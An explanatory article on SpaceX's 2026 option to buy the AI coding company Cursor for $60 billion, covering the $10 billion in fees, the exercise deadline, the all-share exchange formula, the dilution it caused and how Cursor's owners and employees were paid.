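# The SpaceX–Cursor option: a $60 billion purchase or a $10 billion payment

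## The two companies and the deal in outline

In April 2026 the AI coding company Cursor gave SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, the right to buy it for $60 billion. If SpaceX chose not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion. SpaceX decided to buy in June 2026, days after its shares began trading on the stock market, and the purchase closed on 14 August. The market research firm IDC called it the largest deal in the history of AI software (*SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM*, 2026).

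### Cursor

Cursor is a program, but people also use the name for the company that makes it, which is legally named Anysphere, Inc. and based in San Francisco. Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 2022: Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger. Truell is chief executive. Lunnemark left in October 2025 to start an AI safety laboratory, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026).

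The program is a "fork" of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. Cursor's developers built their own version from the editor's published source code and added AI language models. The first release, which Verdict (2026) dates to 2023, helped programmers write and debug code. In its simplest use, a model suggests the next few lines and the programmer accepts or rejects them. Cursor later added agents, which let the programmer describe a whole task in ordinary words. The model then works through the task in many steps, changing files and running the code.

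By February 2026, Cursor's subscriptions were earning revenue at a rate of more than $2 billion a year, and more than half of the 500 largest American companies used the product, The Next Web reported. By June, IDC put the yearly rate near $2.6 billion. Investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion in November 2025, about half of what SpaceX later agreed to pay.

For most of its history, Cursor relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which it paid to use. The investor Tunguz (2026) noted on his blog that all three sell products that compete with Cursor. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had three million weekly users in April 2026, and by then Anthropic's Claude Code was the AI coding tool that professional engineers used most. So whenever a Cursor customer picked one of these companies' models, part of the money went to a competitor. Tunguz added that this dependence reduced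 Cursor's profit margins.

A supplier could also leave. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. OpenAI's reason was that Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. The decision was thus a result of the sale and is weak evidence about how OpenAI would have treated an independent Cursor. But the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and OpenAI did so after working with Cursor for nearly four years.

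Cursor responded to this dependence by training its own models, called Composer. The first came out less than six months before the SpaceX deal. Cursor described the next two in its April announcement. For Composer 1.5, it scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, more than 20-fold. For Composer 2, it added continued pretraining, further training of an existing model on large amounts of text and code. By Cursor's own account, Composer 2 performed close to the best models at a fraction of their cost. Each step also took more computing capacity, or "compute", and the company wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute".

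### SpaceX in April 2026

SpaceX had plenty of compute, which it had owned for less than three months. Musk founded the company in 2002 to build rockets, and by 2025 most of its revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service. On 2 February 2026 it acquired xAI, the AI company that Musk had started in 2023. xAI had bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. The merger combined businesses that Musk already controlled. SpaceX paid in shares, at prices that valued the combined group at $1.25 trillion, according to The Next Web.

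xAI brought with it Grok, a family of language models that people can use on X and in separate apps. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its stock market prospectus dated 1 June, the company counted four major versions since November 2023 and a fifth in training. xAI also brought two groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, in Memphis, Tennessee, and just across the state line in Mississippi. Together they supply about one gigawatt of computing power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX stated that it had the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, against an industry norm of about two years for a new data centre of 100 megawatts.

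SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX made $7.7 billion of capital investments in it, more than three times what it invested in rockets and satellites combined.

Demand for Grok had meanwhile weakened, at least among software developers. Developers use a service called OpenRouter to send requests to models from many companies. According to Tunguz, xAI's traffic there fell from a peak of nearly 6 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a week in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and its figures leave out people who use Grok inside X. SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. But xAI had no coding product comparable to Codex or Claude Code.

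Cursor had a coding tool but too little compute, so it and SpaceX were an obvious match. The two companies were already dealing with each other before the April announcement. SpaceX had hired two of Cursor's engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, and about a week before the announcement, xAI started renting tens of thousands of chips to Cursor so that Cursor could train its newest model.

SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). It filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator's staff review a draft before investors see it. Three weeks later, SpaceX planned to list in late June and raise $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according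 to Reuters' *This week at SpaceX* (2026). Its shares therefore had no market price when it signed with Cursor, although it meant to pay in shares if it bought the company after the listing.

### What a call option and a break-up fee are

SpaceX obtained a call option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something at a price fixed in advance. Suppose a baker wants the empty shop next door, which costs $300,000, but will not know until the autumn whether her bank will lend her the money. She and the owner sign a contract that lets her buy the shop for $300,000 until 31 December and bars him from selling it to anyone else before then. She exercises the option by telling him that she is buying, and he must then sell. She still pays $300,000 if shop prices in the street rise to $350,000 in the meantime, and she can let the option expire if they fall to $200,000.

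Owners seldom grant such a right for free, and the buyer usually makes a nonrefundable payment for it at the start. The shop's owner could instead ask for a payment only if the baker decides not to buy, say $50,000 for the months the owner spent turning down other buyers. This is called a break-up fee. Here it is one sixth of the shop's price, the same proportion as in the SpaceX deal.

In April, SpaceX agreed to pay $10 billion if it decided not to buy Cursor. This differs from the break-up fee in most takeovers, which one side pays if a purchase that both sides have already agreed on fails, for example because a regulator blocks it.

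Reports differed on the deadline. The Next Web wrote in April that the option ran to the end of 2026. ABI Research (2026), a technology research firm, later wrote that SpaceX had 30 days after its listing to act.

Large technology companies had often used a different arrangement with such start-ups, the licence-and-hire deal. The large company pays to license the start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company.

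### The announcement and the dates

SpaceX and Cursor signed two contracts on 19 April 2026. The option agreement gave SpaceX the exclusive right to acquire Cursor. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing capacity, and the two companies would work together on AI models. Two days later, SpaceX announced on X that the companies were working together on "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", and that it could acquire Cursor "later this year for $60 billion" or pay $10 billion for their joint work. Just after the post, the *New York Times* reported an agreed purchase of Cursor for $50 billion, which it attributed to two sources. The newspaper then changed its story to describe an option. Truell wrote that he was excited to work with SpaceX "to scale up Composer", and did not present the deal as a sale.

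SpaceX's post did not make clear what the $10 billion was for. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, interpreted the deal as a $10 billion collaboration with a possible purchase attached. Tunguz described the $10 billion as the price of the option. On either reading, SpaceX would pay the money whether or not it bought Cursor. But SpaceX stated in its prospectus that Cursor would receive the money, in two parts of $1.5 billion and $8.5 billion, if SpaceX ended the option agreement or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had materially breached it. ABI Research called the payment a breakup fee, which is closer to how it worked, though the larger part was labelled a fee for services.

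The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | SpaceX and Cursor sign the option agreement and the compute agreement |
| 21 April | SpaceX announces the arrangement on X |
| 20 May | SpaceX makes its prospectus public |
| 12 June | SpaceX's shares trade for the first time, on the Nasdaq exchange |
| 16 June | SpaceX exercises the option, and the two companies sign the merger agreement |
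| 14 August | The merger closes and Cursor becomes part of SpaceX |

SpaceX held the option for 58 days before using it, and the purchase closed 59 days later. SpaceX went public somewhat earlier than the late June date Reuters had reported and raised the planned $75 billion in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It used the option two trading days after the listing.

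SpaceX and Cursor started working on joint models well before the purchase was complete. In its statement of 16 June, which The National (2026) quoted, SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor "for the past few months". When the purchase was complete, Cursor pointed its customers to Grok 4.6, released that same week, as an early example of what the two could build together.

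## The two April agreements and the $10 billion

SpaceX described the two April contracts in its amended prospectus of 1 June, first in a summary of recent events and then at greater length in the chapter on its business. In the summary it ran them together as "a compute and option agreement", and in the longer passage it took them one at a time. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's lawyers, likewise lists an option agreement and a partnership to speed up the training of models. The merger agreement of June mentions both contracts as well, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*

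Each contract carried one of the two parts of the $10 billion.

### The option agreement

The option agreement gave SpaceX "sole discretion" over whether to buy, so Cursor had no further say after signing. SpaceX's own board still had to approve the purchase, but this was a weak check on Musk because he chaired the board. After the listing, his shares with ten votes each would also let him elect a majority of its members.

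Cursor took on "certain exclusivity obligations", which SpaceX did not specify. Such obligations normally bar a company from seeking or accepting another buyer for a set time.

If SpaceX exercised the option, the two companies would sign a merger agreement at the same time. On 1 June, SpaceX was already referring to the closing conditions in that agreement, which suggests that the companies had worked out much of its text. Cursor would become a SpaceX subsidiary only after the companies met those conditions, which included approval by regulators. SpaceX would then acquire Cursor's cash, staff, technology and customer contracts.

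SpaceX signed before it had finished examining Cursor. By 1 June it had carried out what it called preliminary due diligence, a buyer's inspection of a company's business, technology and operations before committing to a purchase. It expected to continue this work before deciding, and it warned investors that it could not predict whether it would buy Cursor. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO, in *Cursor Wins as SpaceX Investors Lose* (2026), called an option of this kind "pretty unusual" and said it gave SpaceX time to complete its stock market listing and evaluate the purchase.

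### The compute agreement

The compute agreement mainly required SpaceX to give Cursor capacity on its clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models). Cursor could use the capacity for specified purposes, chiefly developing, training and improving AI models. SpaceX did not disclose how many chips it would provide or for how long.

In exchange, Cursor would contribute some of its staff, data, documentation, technical know-how, prompts and software code. SpaceX was particularly interested in the data. Programmers working in Cursor leave a record of what they asked a model to do, how they revised the result and how they designed the software. SpaceX expected this record to help it train Grok.

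SpaceX did not mention a dollar price for the computing capacity. By comparison, its contract with Anthropic, signed in May, was an ordinary sale in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II.

The companies also agreed to work together on SpaceX's existing models, including Grok. Building new models together was only a possibility at that stage. They divided the ownership of the results as follows:

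- Each company kept the technology it already had or developed independently, along with improvements to it. Grok therefore remained SpaceX's property even if Cursor's engineers helped to improve it.
- Any model that the companies developed jointly would belong to both. Each could change it, license it or sell it without giving the other a share of the income.

Under these rules, if SpaceX had decided not to buy, Cursor could have gone on selling a jointly developed model, even in competition with SpaceX. SpaceX would have kept a Grok that had benefited from Cursor's data and staff.

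It is less clear whether Cursor would have kept its access to SpaceX's chips. Fortune (2026) wrote on 16 June that SpaceX could have declined the purchase, paid the fees and continued working with Cursor under their existing contracts. In its account of the deal, SpaceX did not say how long the compute agreement would last after the option ended.

### Two fees with the same triggers

The option agreement promised Cursor a termination fee of $1.5 billion. The compute agreement added a "deferred services fee" of $8.5 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the termination fee on 21 May from the first public version of the prospectus.

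If the baker's $50,000 break-up fee were split the same way, she would owe the shop's owner $7,500 for ending the option and $42,500 under a second contract for work they had agreed to do together.

Both fees would be due if SpaceX chose to terminate the option agreement, or if Cursor terminated it because of a material breach by SpaceX.

A material breach is a failure serious enough to defeat much of the purpose of a contract. Before Cursor could claim the money for such a breach, it had to notify SpaceX and give it a chance to fix the failure, which lawyers call "notice and cure". If SpaceX did not fix it, Cursor could end the agreement and collect the money, or leave the agreement in place and wait to see whether SpaceX would buy the company.

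Both events that trigger the fees concern the option agreement, although 85% of the money came under the compute agreement. If SpaceX had supplied too few chips, it would have breached the compute agreement, but by SpaceX's account that alone would not have triggered either fee. The full contracts may connect the two agreements more closely than SpaceX's summary does. SpaceX also stated the $8.5 billion as a fixed sum and did not tie it to how much work Cursor had done.

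SpaceX would pay the fees in cash if it had completed its initial public offering by the time they were due. Otherwise it could pay in Class A stock, the one-vote shares it planned to sell to the public. SpaceX mentioned no earliest date for ending the option agreement, so it could apparently have ended it before the offering and paid in shares.

The difference mattered considerably to Cursor because SpaceX's shares were hard to sell before the listing. SpaceX also did not state how the companies would have valued the shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation from SpaceX's merger with xAI in February, $10 billion would have been 0.8% of the company.

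After the listing, SpaceX would have had to pay the $10 billion in cash. That was more than the $7.7 billion of capital investment it made in its AI business in the first three months of 2026. But it had just raised about $85.7 billion before costs, including proceeds from the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The $10 billion would have been about 12% of the amount raised. Cursor would have received almost four times the $2.7 billion in cash it had at the end of January.

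### What each outcome would have brought Cursor

SpaceX's account of the two agreements is enough to work out what Cursor would have received in most cases, but not in two important ones.

| Outcome | What Cursor or its owners receive | Does SpaceX's account settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX exercises the option after its listing and the purchase closes | SpaceX shares worth $60 billion, and neither fee | Yes |
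| SpaceX terminates the option agreement | $1.5 billion plus $8.5 billion | Yes |
| SpaceX materially breaches the option agreement, does not put it right, and Cursor terminates | $1.5 billion plus $8.5 billion | Yes |
| SpaceX breaches the option agreement but puts it right in time | No fee for the breach, and the option continues | Yes, by implication |
| The deadline passes and SpaceX has neither bought nor terminated | Probably $10 billion | No |
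| SpaceX exercises the option but regulators block the purchase | Depends on the merger agreement | No |

The first outcome is the one that happened.

It is unclear what would have happened if SpaceX had let the deadline pass. SpaceX listed only terminations as triggers for the fee, and if it had done nothing, neither company would have terminated the option agreement. Read literally, its account would leave Cursor with no fee. Cursor is unlikely to have agreed to that, because SpaceX could then have saved $10 billion by waiting a few weeks.

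SpaceX's other statements suggest the same thing. The summary passage of its prospectus described a right to acquire Cursor "at a predetermined price or pay a fee", and its April post gave the same two alternatives. Fortune reported that SpaceX would owe the money if it "chose not to exercise" the option, which would include letting the deadline pass. The most plausible reading is that the full agreement treats expiry as a termination by SpaceX, but SpaceX did not confirm this in its account of the fees.

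Regulators could have blocked the merger only after SpaceX had exercised the option, because their approval was a condition for closing. With the option already used, the April triggers probably would no longer have applied. The June merger agreement would have determined whether SpaceX owed Cursor anything. In the end, SpaceX had completed the regulatory steps by 12 August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026).

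SpaceX also did not say what would have happened if Cursor had broken its promise of exclusivity. In an ordinary takeover, a company that accepts a better offer often has to pay the first buyer, but SpaceX mentioned no such payment by Cursor.

The two agreements also let SpaceX exercise the option in the autumn even if its shares were still private. But SpaceX did not explain how it would pay the $60 billion in that case, only how it would pay after the listing.

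### The deadline

SpaceX had 30 days to exercise the option. According to its prospectus, this period would begin seven trading days after it completed its initial public offering or on 30 September 2026, whichever came first. The second date protected Cursor against a long delay, because the period would have ended on 30 October even if SpaceX had never gone public.

SpaceX completed the offering on 15 June. US stock exchanges closed for a holiday on 19 June, so the seventh trading day after completion was 25 June. By this count, the period ran from about 25 June to 25 July.

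SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, more than a week before the 30-day period began. The reason is unclear. SpaceX had written that the agreement "generally provides" for this period, which leaves room for exceptions, or the two companies could have agreed to start it earlier. Cursor signed the merger agreement the same day, so it evidently accepted the early exercise.

The Next Web reported an end-of-year deadline, which was therefore at least two months too late. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026) and ABI Research both counted 30 days from the stock market debut, which is nearly right but leaves out the seven trading days.

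### What the press got wrong

The most common mistake was to treat the $10 billion as money that SpaceX had already paid or would pay in every case. The terms SpaceX later published rule out both readings, though they were reasonable guesses from its short post on X. The Next Web wrote in April that SpaceX could exercise the option or "walk away having paid $10B". Hypercall, in a commentary on private markets, said SpaceX pays the sum "regardless of what happens next" and called it the premium, meaning the purchase price of the option.

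Hypercall also quoted a former trader who thought the deal looked more like an option to buy Cursor for $50 billion, for which SpaceX had paid $10 billion plus computing capacity. In fact, SpaceX paid no premium in April, and the option agreement set the price at $60 billion. Under either description, SpaceX would spend $60 billion in total if it bought Cursor and $10 billion if it did not. The comparison is still useful for working out when a purchase made sense, because buying Cursor let SpaceX avoid the $10 billion payment.

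Another mistake is to add the fees to the price. They were an alternative to the purchase, and SpaceX owed neither once it had bought Cursor. Basenor's *SpaceX Amended IPO Filing Signals Major Equity Strategy* gave the $60 billion value and then stated that Cursor was "also entitled" to the two fees, without mentioning the conditions, so a reader could easily conclude that the purchase would cost $70 billion.

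### Why most of the money was a fee for services

Commentators disagreed about what the $10 billion was for. Olson wrote in *Musk Chases the Smart AI Money in $60 Billion Deal* (2026) that SpaceX would pay the money "for the startup's work". OnlyCFO called it "essentially a $10B breakup fee". Each description fits one of the two labels in the prospectus, and Fortune used both, describing a combined break-up fee and deferred services fee.

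The only explanation for the label on the larger amount comes from SpaceX's April post. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that the post presented the $10 billion as payment for the companies' work together. This fits the compute agreement, which required Cursor to provide staff, data and know-how. "Deferred" would then mean that Cursor did the work first and received the money later.

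The conditions for payment fit this explanation less well. An ordinary supplier earns its fee by doing the work, but Cursor would have earned the $8.5 billion only if the option agreement ended, and the sum SpaceX named did not depend on when that happened. The larger fee therefore also worked like a break-up fee. SpaceX gave no reason for dividing the money into $1.5 billion and $8.5 billion.

### Comparison with other break-up fees

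The division greatly affects how the deal compares with others. In US takeovers, a company that backs out of its own sale typically pays a break-up fee of about 2% to 4% of the price. Buyers' break-up fees vary more and are often higher, especially when both sides expect trouble with regulators.

Two well-known examples are of this second kind. In March 2011, the telephone company AT&T agreed to buy its competitor T-Mobile USA from Deutsche Telekom for $39 billion. The US Justice Department sued to stop the purchase, and AT&T gave up that December. It paid Deutsche Telekom $3 billion in cash and handed over rights to radio frequencies, at a total cost it estimated at $4 billion. In September 2022, the software company Adobe agreed to buy Figma, which makes a design program, for about $20 billion. Adobe abandoned the purchase in December 2023 because it saw no way to win approval from European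 and British regulators, and it paid Figma $1 billion.

| Deal | Price | Payment | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX–Cursor, termination fee only | $60 billion | $1.5 billion | 2.5% |
| SpaceX–Cursor, both fees | $60 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% |
| AT&T–T-Mobile, cash only | $39 billion | $3 billion | 7.7% |
| AT&T–T-Mobile, cash and radio frequencies | $39 billion | $4 billion | 10.3% |
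| Adobe–Figma | $20 billion | $1 billion | 5.0% |

The $10 billion is the fairer figure to compare, because SpaceX could not end the option agreement by paying the $1.5 billion alone. As a share of the price, the $10 billion is more than three times what Adobe paid and more than twice AT&T's cash payment, while the $1.5 billion would look quite ordinary. At Adobe's rate, SpaceX would have owed Cursor $3 billion.

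The comparison is limited because AT&T and Adobe had committed to their purchases and paid after regulators obstructed them. SpaceX could decline to buy Cursor for any reason, including a fall in Cursor's value or a change of mind by Musk, while Cursor had to remain available. A seller can reasonably ask more for that freedom than for the risk of a failed regulatory review.

The size of the payment also gave investors reason to expect the purchase. On 4 June, before SpaceX had listed, Fortune (2026) wrote that the purchase looked "highly likely" because of what SpaceX would owe if it cancelled.

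## How $60 billion was turned into SpaceX shares

SpaceX bought Cursor with newly issued Class A shares and almost no cash. The two companies signed a merger agreement on 16 June that fixed Cursor's value at $60 billion and set a formula for converting that value into shares at closing, so neither company knew at signing how many shares the purchase would take. The text of the agreement is in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors.

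### The formula

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide $60 billion by the number of all Cursor shares, including those that employees could still acquire through options and stock units. This gives the value of one Cursor share.
2. Take SpaceX's closing share price on each of the seven trading days before the merger closes, and average the seven prices. Days with more trading count for more.
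3. Divide the value of one Cursor share by SpaceX's average share price. The result is the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares given for each Cursor share.

A stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share later, usually after a set period of work. The unit "vests" when the employee meets the conditions.

On 18 April, the day before the companies signed the option agreement, Cursor had 40.2 million shares outstanding. It had also granted options on 5.1 million more and stock units for up to 1.8 million. That makes 47.1 million in total, so each Cursor share would have been worth about $1,275. The number of SpaceX shares then depends on SpaceX's price:

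| SpaceX's average share price | Exchange ratio, on Cursor's April share count | SpaceX shares and awards for all of Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12.75 | 600 million |
| $150 | 8.50 | 400 million |
| $200 | 6.37 | 300 million |

The last column is $60 billion divided by SpaceX's share price, so it does not depend on how many shares Cursor had. Cursor's share count only determined how its owners divided the total. If Cursor granted more stock units before the closing, its existing owners would each receive a little less, and SpaceX would pay no more.

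The formula treated options in a way that was slightly unfavourable to Cursor's owners. Employees have to pay an exercise price to turn their options into shares, and that money will go to SpaceX, so buyers often add the expected sum to the purchase price. SpaceX and Cursor counted every outstanding option as a full share but added nothing for the exercise price.

The exercise prices of the 5.1 million options are not public. If they averaged $100, the options would have brought in about $506 million. Adding that to the $60 billion would have raised the value of each Cursor share by about $11, or less than 1%.

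### The shares SpaceX issued

SpaceX reported the results in its closing filing on 14 August. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the main numbers, and *SpaceX完成收购Cursor*, a Chinese news item from TMTPost, gives more precise figures for the employee awards.

| What Cursor's owners and staff held | What they received |
|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389,289,254 SpaceX Class A shares |
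| Vested stock units | 1,752,426 Class A shares, before tax withholding |
| Unvested stock units | About 29.13 million SpaceX stock units |
| Options | Options on about 44.37 million SpaceX shares |

These add up to about 464.5 million shares and awards. Dividing $60 billion by that number gives an average SpaceX share price of about $129, which is 4% below the $135 at which SpaceX sold shares in its June offering.

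The 40.2 million Cursor shares outstanding in April became 389.3 million SpaceX shares, an exchange ratio of about 9.7. The ratio would be somewhat lower if employees had exercised options in the meantime. At 9.7, each Cursor share was worth about $1,250, slightly less than the April share count would give, probably because Cursor had granted more stock units since then. SpaceX gave 30.9 million shares and units for Cursor's stock units, far more than the 1.8 million units outstanding in April would have produced.

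SpaceX issued about 391 million shares at closing, roughly 70% as many as the 555.6 million it had offered to the public in its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). Another 73.5 million shares will be issued only if employees stay long enough for their stock units to vest or choose to exercise their options.

New shares dilute existing shareholders, so each owns a smaller part of the company. Nordqvist calculated that the 391 million shares equalled about 3% of the 13.18 billion SpaceX shares outstanding on 28 July. By 15 October, SpaceX had 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares, according to its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The shares issued for Cursor made up 2.9% of that total. An investor who had owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger owned about 0.97% afterwards. If every option and stock unit eventually becomes a share, the Cursor portion rises to about 3.4%.

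Cursor's owners received 2.9% of SpaceX but only about 0.6% of the votes, because all their shares were Class A, which carry one vote each. Class B shares, most of which Musk owns, carry ten votes each.

### Who bore the risk of a change in the share price

A company that pays in shares can promise shares worth a fixed amount or a fixed number of shares. Suppose the baker pays for the $300,000 shop in gold. A fixed-value contract requires her to hand over $300,000 worth of gold, priced on the day she takes the shop. If the contract instead fixes the number at 100 ounces, the owner gains or loses when the price of gold changes between signing and that day.

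SpaceX promised a fixed value, so its own shareholders bore the risk of a fall in the share price until the closing. On the day of signing, SpaceX's shares were more than 56% above the offer price, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, or at about $211. At that price, SpaceX would have needed only about 285 million shares and awards, but it ended up giving 180 million more.

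If the companies had instead fixed the number of shares and awards at 285 million in June, these would have been worth about $37 billion by the closing, and Cursor's owners would have lost $23 billion in two months. Because the number was not fixed, SpaceX's shareholders would have benefited if its share price had risen, since the purchase would have taken fewer shares.

The formula set no upper limit on the number of shares. At an average price of $50, SpaceX would have had to give 1.2 billion shares. Some companies agree on a "collar", a range of share prices outside which the terms change or one side can withdraw, but the SpaceX–Cursor formula had none. Neither company could end the agreement just because SpaceX's share price fell.

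The companies averaged the share price over the seven trading days before the closing, from 5 to 13 August, and part of the fall came just before that period. On 4 August, SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a listed company. Its shares fell more than 8% in late trading that day because it had spent billions of dollars more on capital investment than analysts expected (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed*, 2026). If the average price had been 8% higher, SpaceX would have given about 34 million fewer shares and awards.

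Cursor's owners bore a small risk during those seven days. Suppose SpaceX's shares had closed at $130 on six days and at $120 on the last, with the same amount of trading each day. The average would have been $128.57, and Cursor's owners would have received shares worth only $56 billion at the last day's price. Averaging over several days prevents a single day of unusual trading from setting the price.

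After the closing, Cursor's former owners bore the whole risk on the new shares, with no promise of extra shares if the price fell. Every $10 change in SpaceX's share price changes the value of the 391 million shares by about $3.9 billion. Later in August, a market report on Autobound put SpaceX's shares about 40% below their highest price since the listing. Executives, employees and early investors had just become free to sell more of their shares. According to the report, they were unlikely to do so immediately after such a fall, and the limited number of freely traded shares could amplify price swings in both directions.

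### Did highly valued shares make Cursor cheap?

Some commentators thought SpaceX got a bargain by paying in shares. *Lezárult a SpaceX 60 milliárd dolláros bevásárlása*, an article on the Hungarian technology news site HWSW, described the shares as overpriced and noted that SpaceX kept its cash. If a share is worth less than the $129 investors pay for it, SpaceX gave up less than $60 billion in value.

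The investment research firm Morningstar estimated in *SpaceX* that a SpaceX share was worth $62. At that value, the 464.5 million shares and awards cost SpaceX's shareholders about $29 billion, less than half the stated $60 billion price.

A comparison with revenue supports the same conclusion. SpaceX had revenue of $7.81 billion in the second quarter, a rate of about $31 billion a year. At $129 a share, the stock market valued the company at about $1.7 trillion, 54 times that yearly rate. By Nordqvist's calculation, the $60 billion price was about 23 times Cursor's yearly revenue rate. SpaceX thus paid with shares that were priced higher, relative to revenue, than the company it was buying. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in their costs and growth prospects.

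Morningstar considered SpaceX's shares overvalued, but it still judged the purchase "more or less value-neutral" rather than a bargain. It lowered its estimate of a share's worth from $63 to $62 because it thought the additional revenue from business customers roughly made up for the dilution. This implies that Cursor was worth about as much to SpaceX as the shares it gave up, which Morningstar valued at far less than $60 billion.

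The result also depends on how much SpaceX was really worth. In Morningstar's best case, a SpaceX share was worth $169, including the benefits of the purchase. By issuing shares and awards at $129, SpaceX would then have given up about $78 billion in value. The purchase could still have been worthwhile, because Morningstar raised its best-case estimate from $154 to reflect higher AI revenue, but paying in shares would have been expensive.

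The formula used the August share price, so SpaceX did not benefit from the high price in June either. It could have done so by fixing the number of shares at signing, or by selling shares in June and buying Cursor with the cash.

SpaceX would have had difficulty selling shares to raise the cash. It had just sold $75 billion of shares, and a second sale of almost the same size would probably have lowered the share price. It also could not easily have paid from existing funds. At the end of September, after buying Cursor with almost no cash, it had $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents, which was less than Cursor's price. Its AI business alone had made $15.8 billion of capital investments in the second quarter. Paying in shares let SpaceX keep its cash, which was a clearer advantage than any bargain on the price.

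### If SpaceX had still been private

The merger agreement explains how SpaceX would have paid for Cursor if it had exercised the option before going public, which SpaceX's prospectus did not. The agreement defines SpaceX as a "Private Parent" if it had not completed its initial public offering by the date of the agreement. In that case, the $60 billion and the rest of the formula would have stayed the same, but there would have been no market price to average.

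SpaceX would instead have used the share price from its most recent quarterly "409A" valuation before the closing. Private companies in the United States obtain these valuations, named after a section of the tax code, mainly to set the exercise price of employee options, because an employee can owe extra tax if that price is below the share's fair value at the time of the grant. If the valuation had been $100 a share, Cursor's owners would have received 600 million shares and awards.

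Cursor's owners would have depended on an appraisal obtained by the buyer, and the shares would have been hard to sell. The danger for them was an appraisal that was too high, because the higher the price per share, the fewer shares SpaceX would have had to issue. SpaceX would have used the same valuation to calculate the number of shares if it had owed Cursor a fee under the merger agreement and chosen to pay it in stock.

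The signing date decided which price applied. SpaceX completed its offering on 15 June and signed the merger agreement the next day. If the companies had signed on 12 June, SpaceX would have counted as private and used an appraisal, even though its shares were already trading, because the offering was not yet complete. SpaceX also had other reasons to wait for its listing.

### What founders, investors and employees received

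Cursor had three classes of common shares and six series of preferred shares. Founders and employees usually hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares, which typically let them recover their money before common shareholders receive anything. This protection matters when a company sells for less than its investors paid. It was irrelevant at $60 billion, and each Cursor share, common or preferred, was exchanged for the same number of SpaceX shares.

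On the April count, the $60 billion divided as follows:

| Type of holding | Number | Part of the $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares | 19.4 million | $24.7 billion |
| Common shares | 20.8 million | $26.5 billion |
| Options | 5.1 million | $6.4 billion, before the exercise price |
| Stock units | 1.8 million | $2.3 billion |

The common shares included about 2.6 million "restricted" shares, which employees already owned but could lose if they left too early. The agreement does not show how much each founder held.

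Under Delaware law, shareholders who had not consented to the merger could ask a court to determine the fair value of their Cursor shares and receive that amount instead of SpaceX shares. Everyone else received SpaceX shares, with cash only for fractions of a share.

Employees whose stock units had already vested received SpaceX shares like other owners. SpaceX replaced the remaining awards with equivalent ones of its own:

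- Unvested stock units and restricted shares became SpaceX units and restricted shares. The number changed according to the exchange ratio, but employees still had to work until the same dates to keep them.
- For options, SpaceX multiplied the number by the exchange ratio and divided the exercise price by it. With a ratio of 10, which is close to the actual one, an option to buy 1,000 Cursor shares at $100 each would become an option to buy 10,000 SpaceX shares at $10 each. The employee would pay $100,000 in total in either case.

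The purchase did not by itself let employees collect unvested awards early, although some awards already had terms for faster vesting if the holder lost their job. SpaceX agreed to additional protection for employees who lost their jobs, but left the details out of its public filing. It also promised Cursor's staff at least the same base pay and target cash bonuses for the first year, but not new grants of shares.

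Some shareholders who worked for Cursor had to accept stricter terms. Before the companies signed the merger agreement, these shareholders signed "revest agreements", which usually require people who already own shares outright to earn them again by staying with the company for a further period. Buyers ask for this to keep founders and important engineers who would otherwise be rich enough to leave. Cursor also promised to try to get signatures from others on a list. SpaceX did not publish that list, the length of the new vesting periods or the number of shares they covered.

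### Limits on selling and tax

Cursor's owners could not freely sell their new shares right after the closing, because SpaceX had issued them privately, without registering them with the SEC. Under the SEC's Rule 144, holders of such shares normally have to wait six months before reselling them if the company files regular reports, which here meant until mid-February 2027. The merger agreement also mentions a registration statement for resales, which could allow earlier sales.

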